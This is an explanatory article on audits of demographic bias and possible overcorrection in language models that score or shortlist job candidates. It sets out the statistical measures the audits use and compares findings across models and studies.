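# Demographic bias and overcorrection in language models that evaluate job candidates

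## How do language models judge job candidates, and how is bias measured?

Employers use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to score, rank and shortlist job applications. A resume gives the model the applicant's name and often other signs of sex, race, age or disability. A model shows demographic bias when these signs change its judgment even though the qualifications stay the same. The first audits found models that disadvantaged Black and female candidates. Many later audits have found bias in the opposite direction and some have found none, so researchers now ask whether measures against discrimination overcorrected the models. The findings differ partly because the same model can look biased or neutral depending on the question an auditor asks it and the statistic the auditor computes from the answers.

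### From text prediction to a hiring judgment

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Developers build one in two stages. First, they adjust the function's internal numbers until it predicts a huge body of human writing well. The result, called a pre-trained or base model, only continues text. Given a resume and asked whether to interview the candidate, it may produce an answer, another question or a second resume. In the second stage, called post-training, developers train the model further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers so that it follows instructions and behaves acceptably. This stage commonly includes training against discriminatory output.

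Post-training also makes a model usable as a recruiter. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) asked 29 models to make hiring decisions about invented candidates. On a measure of fit where 0 means that candidates' qualifications explain none of the variation in decisions, the pre-trained models scored about 0 and the post-trained models scored 0.29. The study also includes ten pairs of a pre-trained model and its post-trained counterpart, which can be compared to see what post-training changed.

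Companies use the model as one part of a larger system. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. Software collects the applications, prepares the text, and gives it to the model with the job requirements and screening rules. The model returns an assessment, and a recruiter or an automatic rule acts on it. Some systems skip the explicit judgment and retrieve the resumes whose text is mathematically most similar to the job advertisement. When the model does give a judgment, it takes one of a few forms.

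| Format | What the model returns | Where a disparity shows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Advance or reject, one applicant at a time | Different rates of "yes" |
| Score | A grade from 1 to 5, or a number from 0 to 100 | Different averages, or different shares above a cutoff |
| Rubric | Present, absent or unclear for each qualification | More credit for the same evidence |
| Pairwise choice | The stronger of two applicants, or a tie | One group wins more than half of the equal pairs |
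| Ranking | An order for a whole list | One group sits nearer the top |

The yes-or-no format is the closest to the older experiments on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), an audit of fourteen models, used a prompt that casts the model as a hiring manager, shows it one job posting and one candidate profile, and requires a one-word answer, "yes" or "no", on whether the candidate should get a phone screen. These answers are easy to count but lose information. MiniMax-M3, one of four models that Roy and colleagues tested, shortlisted every version of a backend software engineer's resume every time in this format. When it scored the resume out of 100, the average was 72.0 for the original, 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications, and 81.2 after they added three preferred ones.

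A few points lost because of an applicant's name would go unnoticed in the same way. But where many applicants score close to the cutoff, a small shift in scores could change many outcomes. The same score can also mean different things from different models. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no answers ranged from 53 to 73, so a score of 60 would pass by one model's standard and clearly fail by another's.

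Comparisons also raise the question of what a model should do with two equally good candidates. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) treats abstention as the correct answer, since neither candidate is better qualified. Many systems do not allow abstention, because an employer who wants the top ten applicants needs a ranking. If the model has to choose, the fair result is for each group to win about half the time over many equal pairs. Forcing a choice can therefore make a very faint preference visible.

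Comparing candidates in one prompt can also produce a position effect, a preference for a candidate because of where the application appears in the prompt. All four models in Roy and colleagues' experiment picked the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) avoids this by having the model score each resume alone and comparing the scores afterwards. This is somewhat less realistic, since recruiters often weigh applicants against each other. For that reason, *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), a study of freelancers on the Malt platform, follows its main analysis of single profiles with one where the model ranks three profiles for the same project.

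### Guardrails and overcorrection

A guardrail is any measure meant to keep a model from discriminating. Developers can build one into post-training, for example by rewarding answers that treat groups alike. An employer who buys access to a finished model cannot do that, but can instruct it in the prompt to disregard race and sex. The employer can also edit the resume before the model reads it, most simply by deleting the name. Engineers can also look for signals inside the model that track race or sex and dampen them while it runs.

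Prompt instructions are easier to study than post-training because anyone can run the same resumes with and without an instruction. With post-training, outsiders see only the finished model unless the developer has also released the pre-trained version. Matched pairs of pre-trained and post-trained models, like those Wang, Shen and Thaler assembled, are therefore especially important evidence about causes.

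Suppose a model advances applicants with White-sounding names 2 percentage points more often than identical applicants with Black-sounding names, and someone then adds a guardrail. If the disparity shrinks to half a point, the guardrail has produced a correction, which is a movement of the disparity towards zero. If applicants with Black-sounding names end up 2 points ahead, it has produced an overcorrection, which reverses the disparity and puts the group once favoured at a disadvantage. If the disparity grows to 4 points in the original direction, the guardrail has produced amplification.

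Researchers use looser terms. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a test of gender bias in resume scoring, uses "overdebiasing" for models that mark men down. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applies the term "prosocial overcorrection" to cases in which models favour non-White candidates over White ones when the job advertisement is worded inclusively. Both terms describe the direction of a bias, but showing overcorrection in the strict sense also requires knowing the model's earlier bias. A model that favours women may have favoured men before post-training, or it may have favoured women slightly from the start, and a single audit of the finished model cannot show which.

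### The experiments on human employers

Most of these audits use a method that is older than language models. Economists had long known that Black workers in the United States earned less than White workers and were more often unemployed, but survey data could not show how much of this came from discrimination, because employers see things about applicants that surveys leave out. Some researchers sent pairs of trained actors, one Black and one White, to apply for the same jobs. But the two actors could never be identical, and they knew the study's purpose.

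Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used fictitious resumes instead of actors. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent 4,870 resumes in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs. Most advertisements got two stronger and two weaker resumes, and the researchers randomly gave one of each kind a distinctively Black name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Jerome and Maurice, which were far more common among Black people but which many respondents did not identify as Black.

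Resumes with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. This is a difference of 3.20 percentage points, or 50% more callbacks for White-sounding names. A White-sounding name increased callbacks about as much as eight additional years of work experience. Better credentials did not close the gap, since a stronger resume raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White-sounding names but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black-sounding names.

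Most employers treated the two groups the same, mainly because 83% of the advertisements produced no callback for anyone. Where employers treated the groups differently, they favoured the White-sounding names in 111 cases and the Black-sounding names in 46. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that a callback is not a job offer, that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that people with distinctive names do not represent everyone in their group.

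Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 large firms, covering up to 125 entry-level vacancies per firm, each in a different county, with up to eight applications per vacancy. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 23.0% of those with Black-sounding names, an estimated penalty of 2.1 percentage points for a Black-sounding name.

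The study's larger scale also made it possible to examine individual firms. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was almost exactly zero, but the gaps at individual firms had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. Similarly, a language model that screens candidates for many occupations can have an average gender gap of zero and still discriminate substantially, favouring men in some occupations and women in others.

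Wang, Shen and Thaler pooled past experiments of this type. Employers gave equally qualified Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses than White candidates, and disabled candidates 41% fewer than non-disabled ones, while women had a 4% advantage. Comparing a model's behaviour with these figures shows whether it appears to copy human practice or reverse it.

Auditors can measure bias in a language model with a paired-resume audit, which compares how the model judges two applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name. Models are easier to test this way than employers because an auditor can submit the same resume twice in separate sessions, and the model has no record of the first when it evaluates the second. A recruiter would notice the same resume under two names, so field experiments had to send different resumes and rely on random assignment to even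 out the differences.

Names may not be a clean signal of race or gender, because they can also suggest social class or nationality. A model that marks down "Tyrone" might be reacting to associations with poverty as well as race. For this reason, *JobFair* avoids names and inserts the line "Gender: Male" or "Gender: Female" into the resume. Kline and colleagues studied employers and could not detect differences in how first names performed within each combination of race and sex, which suggests that employers inferred mainly race and sex from the names. The same may not be true of a language model, which may have learned other associations from the contexts in which particular names appear in its training text. An explicit label removes the ambiguity, but real resumes in the United States seldom include one, and it may make it obvious to the model that gender is being tested.

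### Callback gap and McNemar's test

The simplest measure is the callback gap, the difference between two groups' rates of being advanced, in percentage points. For race it is

$$\text{callback gap} = (P_{\text{White}} - P_{\text{Black}}) \times 100$$

where each $P$ is the share of that group's applications that the model advances. With this order of subtraction a positive number favours White-coded names and a negative number favours Black-coded names. Some researchers subtract the other way round, so a bare plus or minus sign tells a reader nothing.

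In a paired audit the gap has a convenient property. Every pair ends in one of four ways: the model advances both applications, neither, only the White-coded one or only the Black-coded one. If $N$ is the number of pairs, $a$ the number in which both advance, $b$ the number in which only the White-coded name does and $c$ the number in which only the Black-coded name does, then

$$P_{\text{White}} - P_{\text{Black}} = \frac{a+b}{N} - \frac{a+c}{N} = \frac{b-c}{N}$$

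Pairs with equal treatment cancel out, so only the discordant pairs, in which one candidate advances and the other does not, show the direction of any bias.

For example, Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of applications, four for each of 6,006 real job postings. Each pair had one candidate with a White-coded name and one with a Black-coded name. The model advanced about 91% of all applications, including both candidates in roughly 21,000 pairs. It advanced only the White-coded candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-coded candidate in 443. Dividing the difference of 510 pairs by 24,024 gives a callback gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-coded names.

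Chance alone would produce some imbalance. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, asks how large an imbalance one should expect if the names made no systematic difference. In that case each discordant pair would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the 1,396 discordant pairs would split at about 698 each, give or take 19. The actual 953 is 255 above the expected number, more than thirteen times the typical deviation. The test expresses this as

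$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(510-1)^2}{1396} \approx 185.6$$

The 1 in the numerator adjusts slightly for counts being whole numbers; without it, the result is 186.3. Values above 3.84 are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would almost never produce a value near 186.

Statistical significance does not show that the effect is large. With this many discordant pairs, an imbalance of about 75, or 0.3 percentage points, would have been significant. A large audit may produce a significant result for a difference that affects few applicants, while a small audit may miss a difference that matters.

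The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but four pairs built on the same job posting are not. Gao and colleagues therefore used a bootstrap, redrawing their sample of postings 2,000 times and recomputing the gap each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points, so the finding does not depend on treating the pairs as independent.

A small gap does not prove that a model ignores names. GPT-oss-120b, another model in the same audit, split on 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but the splits favored each group about equally often, so the gap was close to zero. Some of these splits are probably noise rather than a response to names. Gao and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer every time, which should make the output repeatable, but Roy and colleagues used the same setting and still ran each resume twenty times to allow for variation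 between runs. Random variation affects both groups equally, so it cancels out in the gap, as do name effects that point in opposite directions.

### Why the gap and the impact ratio can disagree

The other common measure is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

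A ratio of 1 means equal selection rates. US practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, based on the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Under that rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. In December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, approved the withdrawal of the employee selection guidelines that contain the rule, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). New York City's Local Law 144 separately requires the ratio in bias audits of automated hiring tools.

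One measure subtracts the two groups' pass rates and the other divides them, so the same gap can give different ratios depending on how selective the employer is. With a gap of 2.12 percentage points, if the favoured group's pass rate is 50%, the other group's is 47.88% and the ratio is 0.96. If the favoured group's pass rate is only 6%, the other group's is 3.88% and the ratio is 0.65, well below the threshold. The real cases show the same pattern.

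| Who screened | Rate for White-coded names | Rate for Black-coded names | Gap in favour of White-coded names | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.20 points | 0.67 |
| Employers in Kline and colleagues | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 points | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo in Gao and colleagues | about 92% | about 90% | 2.12 points | 0.98 |

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is almost the same as that of the large employers in the 2022 experiment. (Gao and colleagues put the employers' gap at 1.6 points and conclude that the model's was larger, but the headline figure in the original is 2.1.) Its ratio looks close to neutral. Both descriptions are accurate, but a model that accepts nine out of ten applicants has little room to show a disparity in acceptances. The same counts show a larger disparity in rejections, because the model turned down Black-coded names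 about a quarter more often than White-coded ones. An employer who wanted ten interviews from a thousand applications would have to make the model far stricter, and these numbers don't show whether the gap would then stay at 2 points, shrink or grow.

Scores and rankings need another step before either measure applies. *JobFair* has a model score three versions of each resume from 0 to 10, one male, one female and one with no gender, and then ranks the three. The neutral version can show whether the female label raised the score or the male label lowered it. For the impact ratio, the male version counts as selected if it ranks at least as high as the female version, and the same rule applies to the female version, so both count as selected in a tie.

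The ratio depends on whether ties are counted. Suppose that of 100 resumes, 60 tie, 30 favour the woman and 10 favour the man. If a tie counts for both, the men's ratio is 70 divided by 90, or 0.78. If ties are left out, it is 10 divided by 30, or 0.33. Forced-choice audits don't allow ties, which is one reason they can report much larger gaps than audits that score each resume separately.

The 0.8 threshold is given more weight than the evidence supports. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the measures that researchers apply to hiring tools in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*. They point out that 0.8 rests on legal precedent and tradition, with no evidence so far that it marks unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9 would. They also found that three quarters of the results they examined had no estimate of variability, a serious omission for a measure with a cutoff.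 If a tool's impact ratio averages 0.85 but varies widely between jobs or batches of applicants, it will fall below 0.8 much more often than the ratio of a steadier tool with the same average.

### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

A paired-resume audit changes only the signal of group membership, so it detects unequal treatment of otherwise identical applications. The four-fifths rule was created to compare selection rates among actual applicants, who differ in education, experience and much else. Kline and colleagues cite two lawsuits from 2019 that illustrate the distinction. In one, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued a trucking company over a physical abilities test that every applicant had to take and that, the agency alleged, disproportionately screened out women. In the other, the agency sued a retail chain whose staff had told a man that the company did not consider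 men for sales positions.

The two kinds of disparity can even point in opposite directions. Suppose that 30% of applicants from group A and 20% from group B hold a certificate, and that a model advances all of the certificate holders and nobody else. A paired audit finds no gap, because changing the name doesn't change the model's decision. The impact ratio in the real pool is 20 divided by 30, or 0.67. Now suppose that the model also favours group B by advancing some of its applicants who lack the certificate, equal to 2% of all group B applicants. The paired audit now finds a preference for group B, but the impact ratio is 0.73, which still counts as a warning sign of disadvantage to group B.

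A model that favours Black or female names in an audit may not produce better outcomes for Black or female applicants. An employer's records can also show a poor impact ratio even if the model did not react to anyone's race or sex. An impact ratio from a paired audit applies the legal measure of outcomes to a difference in treatment, so even a value of 0.98 means that some applicants lost an interview because of a name. Kline and colleagues add that callback tests like theirs, including audits modelled on their experiment, would miss bias that appears at a later stage of hiring or among applicants stronger or weaker than the invented ones.

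## What did the first audits find?

The first audits of language models as recruiters came out between late 2023 and early 2025. Many of them tested GPT-3.5, which was then available free through ChatGPT. Several found that Black candidates, especially Black men, did worse than otherwise identical White candidates. Some found bias against women and others found bias in their favor, while one of the earliest studies found no racial or gender bias.

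### Matching resumes by text similarity

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, reported the most lopsided results. They tested three embedding models. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that works like a set of coordinates, with similar texts placed close together. An employer can convert a job description and a stack of resumes into embeddings, then retrieve the resumes closest to the description.

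The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. If $v_r$ is the embedding of a resume and $v_d$ that of a job description, each scaled to length 1, then

$$\text{sim}(r,d) = v_r \cdot v_d = \sum_k v_{r,k}\,v_{d,k}$$

The similarity score is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. The candidate's name is part of the text, so a different name slightly changes the resume's embedding and its similarity to the job. Even a slight change may matter. Resumes from the right occupation scored on average only 0.0437 higher than resumes from the wrong one, so scores within a single occupation probably differed very little.

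Wilson and Caliskan used 554 resumes and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including accountants, designers and secondary school teachers. They put a name at the top of each resume, using 20 first names for each combination of race and sex. The surname was always Williams, which nearly equal numbers of Black and White Americans have. For each job description, they selected the 10% of resumes with the highest similarity, then tested whether the groups were equally represented among them. White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's names in 11.1%.

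These percentages count tests, not candidates. White-associated names did not win 85% of the places. They won significantly more than half in 85.1% of the tests, by margins that could be large or small. (The paper gives the number of tests as 27, one for each model and occupation, but 8.6% of 27 is not a whole number, so the race figures must rest on some other count.)

Black men did worst. White men had the advantage over them in all 27 tests, and Black women had the advantage over them in two thirds. White men and White women mostly did equally well, with women ahead slightly more often. Within each race, then, women did at least as well as men, which is hard to reconcile with the overall advantage for men's names, so the gender result deserves less confidence.

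Much of the race effect could be a response to how often a name appears in text rather than to the race it suggests. To mirror the US population, the researchers chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names. When they replaced these with White names about as common as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names favored in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%. The original figures may still describe a real applicant pool, where White names are more common.

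These results don't show how a chat model would judge a candidate if an employer asked it to. The three models started from Mistral-7B, a pre-trained model, and their further training taught them mainly to place related texts close together and unrelated texts far apart. A similarity score involves no judgment about whether someone is qualified and contains no answer for a guardrail to change, whereas a chat model gives an answer that post-training may have shaped. A company that retrieves a longlist by similarity and then has a chat model score it could have a different bias at each step.

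### GPT-3.5 as a recruiter

In March 2024 the Bloomberg reporters Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti published a test of GPT-3.5. They put demographically distinctive names on equally qualified resumes and asked the model 1,000 times to rank the candidates for a real job opening. For a financial analyst position, names distinctive of Black Americans were the least likely to be ranked first, while Asian women and White men typically did better, The Business of Fashion reported. For human resources and retail positions, by contrast, GPT-3.5 seldom ranked men first, according to ZDNET, and for the human resources job it ranked Hispanic women first nearly twice as often as any group of men. FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024) quotes the reporters' conclusion that the disparities would fail benchmarks for job discrimination.

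Ranking forces a choice, so even a slight preference can decide who comes first. Wilson and Caliskan cite Bloomberg's finding that Black women came first in 11% of the tests for a software engineering role. If the candidates came equally from eight groups (four ethnic groups, each with men and women), an even split would give each group 12.5%. Black women's impact ratio would still fall below 0.8 if the most successful group came first in more than 13.75% of the tests. In *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, Aline Lerner, who writes for the interview-practice company interviewing.io, disputed the reporters' claim of racial bias and questioned their significance testing.

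Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, were inspired by Bloomberg but asked GPT-3.5 for scores. They used one resume for each of ten occupations, from cashier to chief executive, and submitted each resume under 32 different names, four for each sex in each of four racial or ethnic groups. The model scored each version from 1 to 100 on three questions, 50 times per question, which produced 48,000 scores.

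The racial and gender gaps in GPT-3.5's scores depended on what the prompt asked. When it asked for a rating, candidates with White names scored 1.14 points higher than those with Asian names, 0.91 higher than those with Black names and 0.75 higher than those with Hispanic names. When it asked how likely the model was to invite the candidate for an interview, the racial differences were not significant, and women scored 0.28 points below men, a difference that narrowly missed significance. When it asked about hiring the candidate, neither race nor gender had a significant effect. The researchers had also planned to use two nameless versions as a baseline, one headed "anonymous" and the other "anonymized", but the model scored them so differently that the researchers left both out of the analysis. Since such a trivial change in wording affected the scores, some of the model's reactions to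 individual names may also have little to do with race or gender.

Armstrong and colleagues found stronger stereotypes when they had the same model write resumes for these names. Women's resumes listed about 16 months less work experience than men's. Of the 80 resumes for Asian names, 15 included work and education in Asia, although the prompt placed the applicant in the United States. None of the resumes for Black or White names mentioned work or study abroad. A model can evidently associate names with stereotypes that barely affect how it scores finished resumes.

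### Why Black men and Black women need separate results

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these early audits. The researchers downloaded 25,000 real resumes for 20 entry-level positions and split them into work experience, education and skills. They recombined these parts at random into about 361,000 fictitious resumes and gave each a random name that signalled both race and sex. GPT-3.5 then scored each resume from 0 to 100. Because the qualifications were random, the average score should have been nearly the same for every group.

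They did not. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, White women 0.223 higher and Black men 0.303 lower.

| Score relative to White men | Men | Women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.223 | +0.223 |
| Black | −0.303 | +0.379 | +0.682 |
| Black minus White | −0.303 | +0.156 | |

An audit that looked only at race would have averaged the two figures in the bottom row:

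$$\frac{-0.303 + 0.156}{2} \approx -0.074$$

When An and colleagues ignored the interaction with gender, the race gap was not significant at the 5% level, because the model marked Black men down and Black women up and the two effects mostly cancelled out. The average gender gap, 0.452 points in favour of women, is also misleading, because the gap was three times as large among Black candidates as among White ones. Wang and colleagues, in *JobFair*, summarise the study as finding bias against men and against Black candidates, although Black women had the highest scores of all.

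GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average difference of 0.3 points out of 100 could mean that about 6% of resumes moved by a full five points. Some of those would cross a cutoff. With a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of candidates reached, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than White men, White women were 1.4 points more likely, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely. These differences imply pass rates of roughly 36% for Black women and 33% for Black men. The impact ratio between them would be about 0.91, which is above the 0.8 threshold and so would not be flagged.

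The pattern held whether jobs had many or few female or Black workers, and it held when the prompt included a full job posting. But women's advantage was larger and Black men's disadvantage smaller for candidates from California and New York than for those from Florida, Georgia and Texas. An and colleagues call this only suggestive evidence that the model responds to the politics of a place, because they had data for just five states.

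The version that An and colleagues published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b, and estimated differences in hiring probability of about 1 to 3 percentage points. In their own summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers report that all five models favoured women and most gave Black men lower scores. They suggest there that training against bias may have overcompensated for some biases while introducing others, but their experiment did not test this.

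Models do not favor Black women in every setting. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about a named person, for example in negotiations over a car, and names associated with Black women got the worst outcomes. The user in these cases wants a price or a prediction, and a name may suggest how much money someone has. Grading a resume is a different task, since the resume already states the person's qualifications. Within hiring, *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared six combinations of race and gender with resumes that had no name, and found that the direction of bias varied by model, job and group.

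### No bias, and bias against men

Veldanda and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude match real resumes to job categories. *JobFair* reports that they detected no racial or gender bias. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* reports that GPT-3.5 did react to pregnancy status and political affiliation, and mentions another study that found extensive racial and gender bias in the same version of the model. Veldanda and colleagues' null result offers limited reassurance because telling a teacher's resume from an accountant's is much easier than deciding which of two accountants to interview, so a name is less likely to change the answer.

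Other early results differed from the human pattern. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that Claude 2 favoured women and non-White people in some hypothetical decisions. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) had several models evaluate applicants for teaching jobs and found moderate differences in favour of women and racial minorities. *JobFair* describes these differences as not significant.

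*JobFair* found the clearest disadvantage to men. It used 300 real resumes from healthcare, finance and construction, each with a line stating the candidate's gender. All ten models ranked the female versions higher on average, and for seven the difference was significant in at least one industry, even after a strict correction for the number of tests. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, it was significant in all three. For four models, men's impact ratio was below 0.8 in at least two industries.

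In finance, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both scored the female versions of the resumes about 0.3 points out of 10 higher than the male versions, but the versions without a gender line show that the gap arose differently in each model. GPT-3.5 gave these neutral resumes an average of 8.49, the female versions 8.39 and the male versions 8.07, so the male label lowered the score. GPT-4o gave the neutral resumes 7.78, the male versions 7.94 and the female versions 8.24, so both labels raised the score, and the female label raised it more. An audit that compared only men with women would have missed this difference.

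### Comparing the audits of GPT-3.5

Several audits tested some version of GPT-3.5, so readers can compare their designs with the model held roughly constant. The table below covers five of them. One, by Gao and colleagues, came out later but included the 2023 model.

| Audit | Signal | Task | Gender result | Race result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Name | Rank a list | Varied by job | Black names least often first for financial analyst |
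| Armstrong and colleagues | Name | Score from 1 to 100 | Men ahead by 0.28 on one question, not significant | White names ahead on one question of three |
| An and colleagues | Name | Score from 0 to 100 | Women ahead by 0.45 | Black men behind White men, Black women ahead of White women |
| *JobFair* | Gender line | Score from 0 to 10 | Women ahead by 0.21 to 0.35 | Not tested |
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Yes or no | Men ahead by 1.92 percentage points | White names ahead by 2.12 percentage points |

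The findings of Armstrong and colleagues and *JobFair* come closest to contradicting each other, because both studies used the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. *JobFair* found a gap in favour of women equivalent to 2 to 3.5 points on a 100-point scale, many times larger than any gender gap Armstrong and colleagues found. But *JobFair* stated gender explicitly ("Gender: Female"), while Armstrong and colleagues implied it through names such as "Allison Baker", and a model trained to avoid sexism may respond more strongly to the explicit line. *JobFair* also told the model that its score would determine whether the candidate was hired and asked for a written justification, while Armstrong and colleagues asked only for a number. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so the cause of the difference remains unknown.

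Armstrong et al. and An et al. both used names to signal gender and had models score resumes out of 100, but they found gender differences in opposite directions. Armstrong et al. used ten edited resumes for jobs at every level, while An et al. used randomly assembled resumes for entry-level jobs. Both differences were under half a point, and a preference that small could plausibly change direction with the occupation or the choice of names.

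Results for other models varied too. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) asked several mid-sized open-source models whether a man or an equally qualified woman should get an interview for each of 332,044 real job postings. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. Gao and colleagues asked every model in their study the same yes-or-no question and found that only GPT-3.5 favoured men, while the newer models favoured women or neither.

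## Do newer models favour female and Black candidates?

Many newer models favour female and Black candidates, though usually by less than one percentage point. The main evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who put the same question to fourteen models from eight developers, released between May 2023 and April 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, favoured White-coded and male names. None of the later models did so to a statistically significant degree, and most favoured Black-coded and female names. This may not be a reversal between generations, because some other models from 2023 already rated women and minority candidates higher.

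### Fourteen models and one yes-or-no question

Gao and colleagues copied the design of the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters as closely as they could. They took entry-level US job postings from the data company Revelio Labs and matched the mix of employers to the large firms in that experiment. For each posting they invented four pairs of profiles, with schools and past employers that suited the area and industry. To test for gender bias, they compared men with women of the same race, which produced 48,048 pairs per model. They left xAI's Grok-4.1-fast out of this test.

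The table shows the results for eight of the models. Each cell shows which group had the higher callback rate and by how many percentage points.

| Model | Developer | Release | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | OpenAI | May 2023 | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | March 2024 | Black, 0.35 (not significant) | Women, 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | July 2024 | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 |
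| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | July 2024 | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Google | June 2025 | Black, 0.37 | Women, 0.03 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | August 2025 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | March 2026 | Black, 0.14 (not significant) | Men, 0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | Zhipu | April 2026 | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |

Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black-coded names and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results, those for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, are no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold because running fourteen tests can produce a significant result by chance. Ten of the twelve later models in the gender test favoured women, and nine of those results remain significant after the correction.

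The four models without a significant race gap also slightly favoured Black-coded names, so all thirteen models favoured them to some degree. If the results were independent and each model were equally likely to favour either group, this would happen about once in 8,000 tries. But the results are not independent, because the models drew on the same lists of names and judged the same postings. A few unusual names could have shifted several models' results in the same direction.

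Most of the gaps are small. The median race gap among the later models is 0.61 percentage points, or about six more callbacks per thousand applications for Black-coded names than for White-coded ones. Only Llama-3.1-8B had a gap larger than the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found in the opposite direction among large employers. GPT-5.4-mini's 95% interval runs from 0.48 points in favour of Black-coded names to 0.21 points in favour of White-coded ones, which rules out a gap as large as the employers'.

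Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 percentage points. It advanced only about 25% of candidates, so this gap means that roughly 28% of women and 22% of men passed. The men's impact ratio is therefore about 0.79, just below the 0.8 threshold, and no other gap in the audit comes close to that threshold. In 3,926 of the 5,063 pairs where Claude 3 Haiku advanced only one candidate, it chose the woman.

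### Real applications for teaching jobs

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used real applications rather than invented profiles. They obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request and kept the 801 that included both a resume and a recorded video interview. Each model read the job description, the resume and a transcript of the interview, then summarised the candidate's strengths and weaknesses and gave ratings from 1 to 5, ending with an overall hiring recommendation.

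The researchers first compared GPT-3.5's ratings of the actual applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants if only a 5 counted as a pass, but less often if a 4 was enough. With a cutoff of 3, the groups' pass rates were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, and the groups may have differed in their real qualifications, so these figures could not show whether the model was biased.

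Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. They changed the name, title and pronouns, and replaced the applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities chosen at random. As a check, they asked the models to state each candidate's race and sex, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

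The eight models rated female versions moderately higher than male ones, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian versions above White ones. The racial differences were smaller in the two models from the French company Mistral. The journal version of the study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), added three newer models, for a total of eleven, and still found a slight preference for women and non-White candidates.

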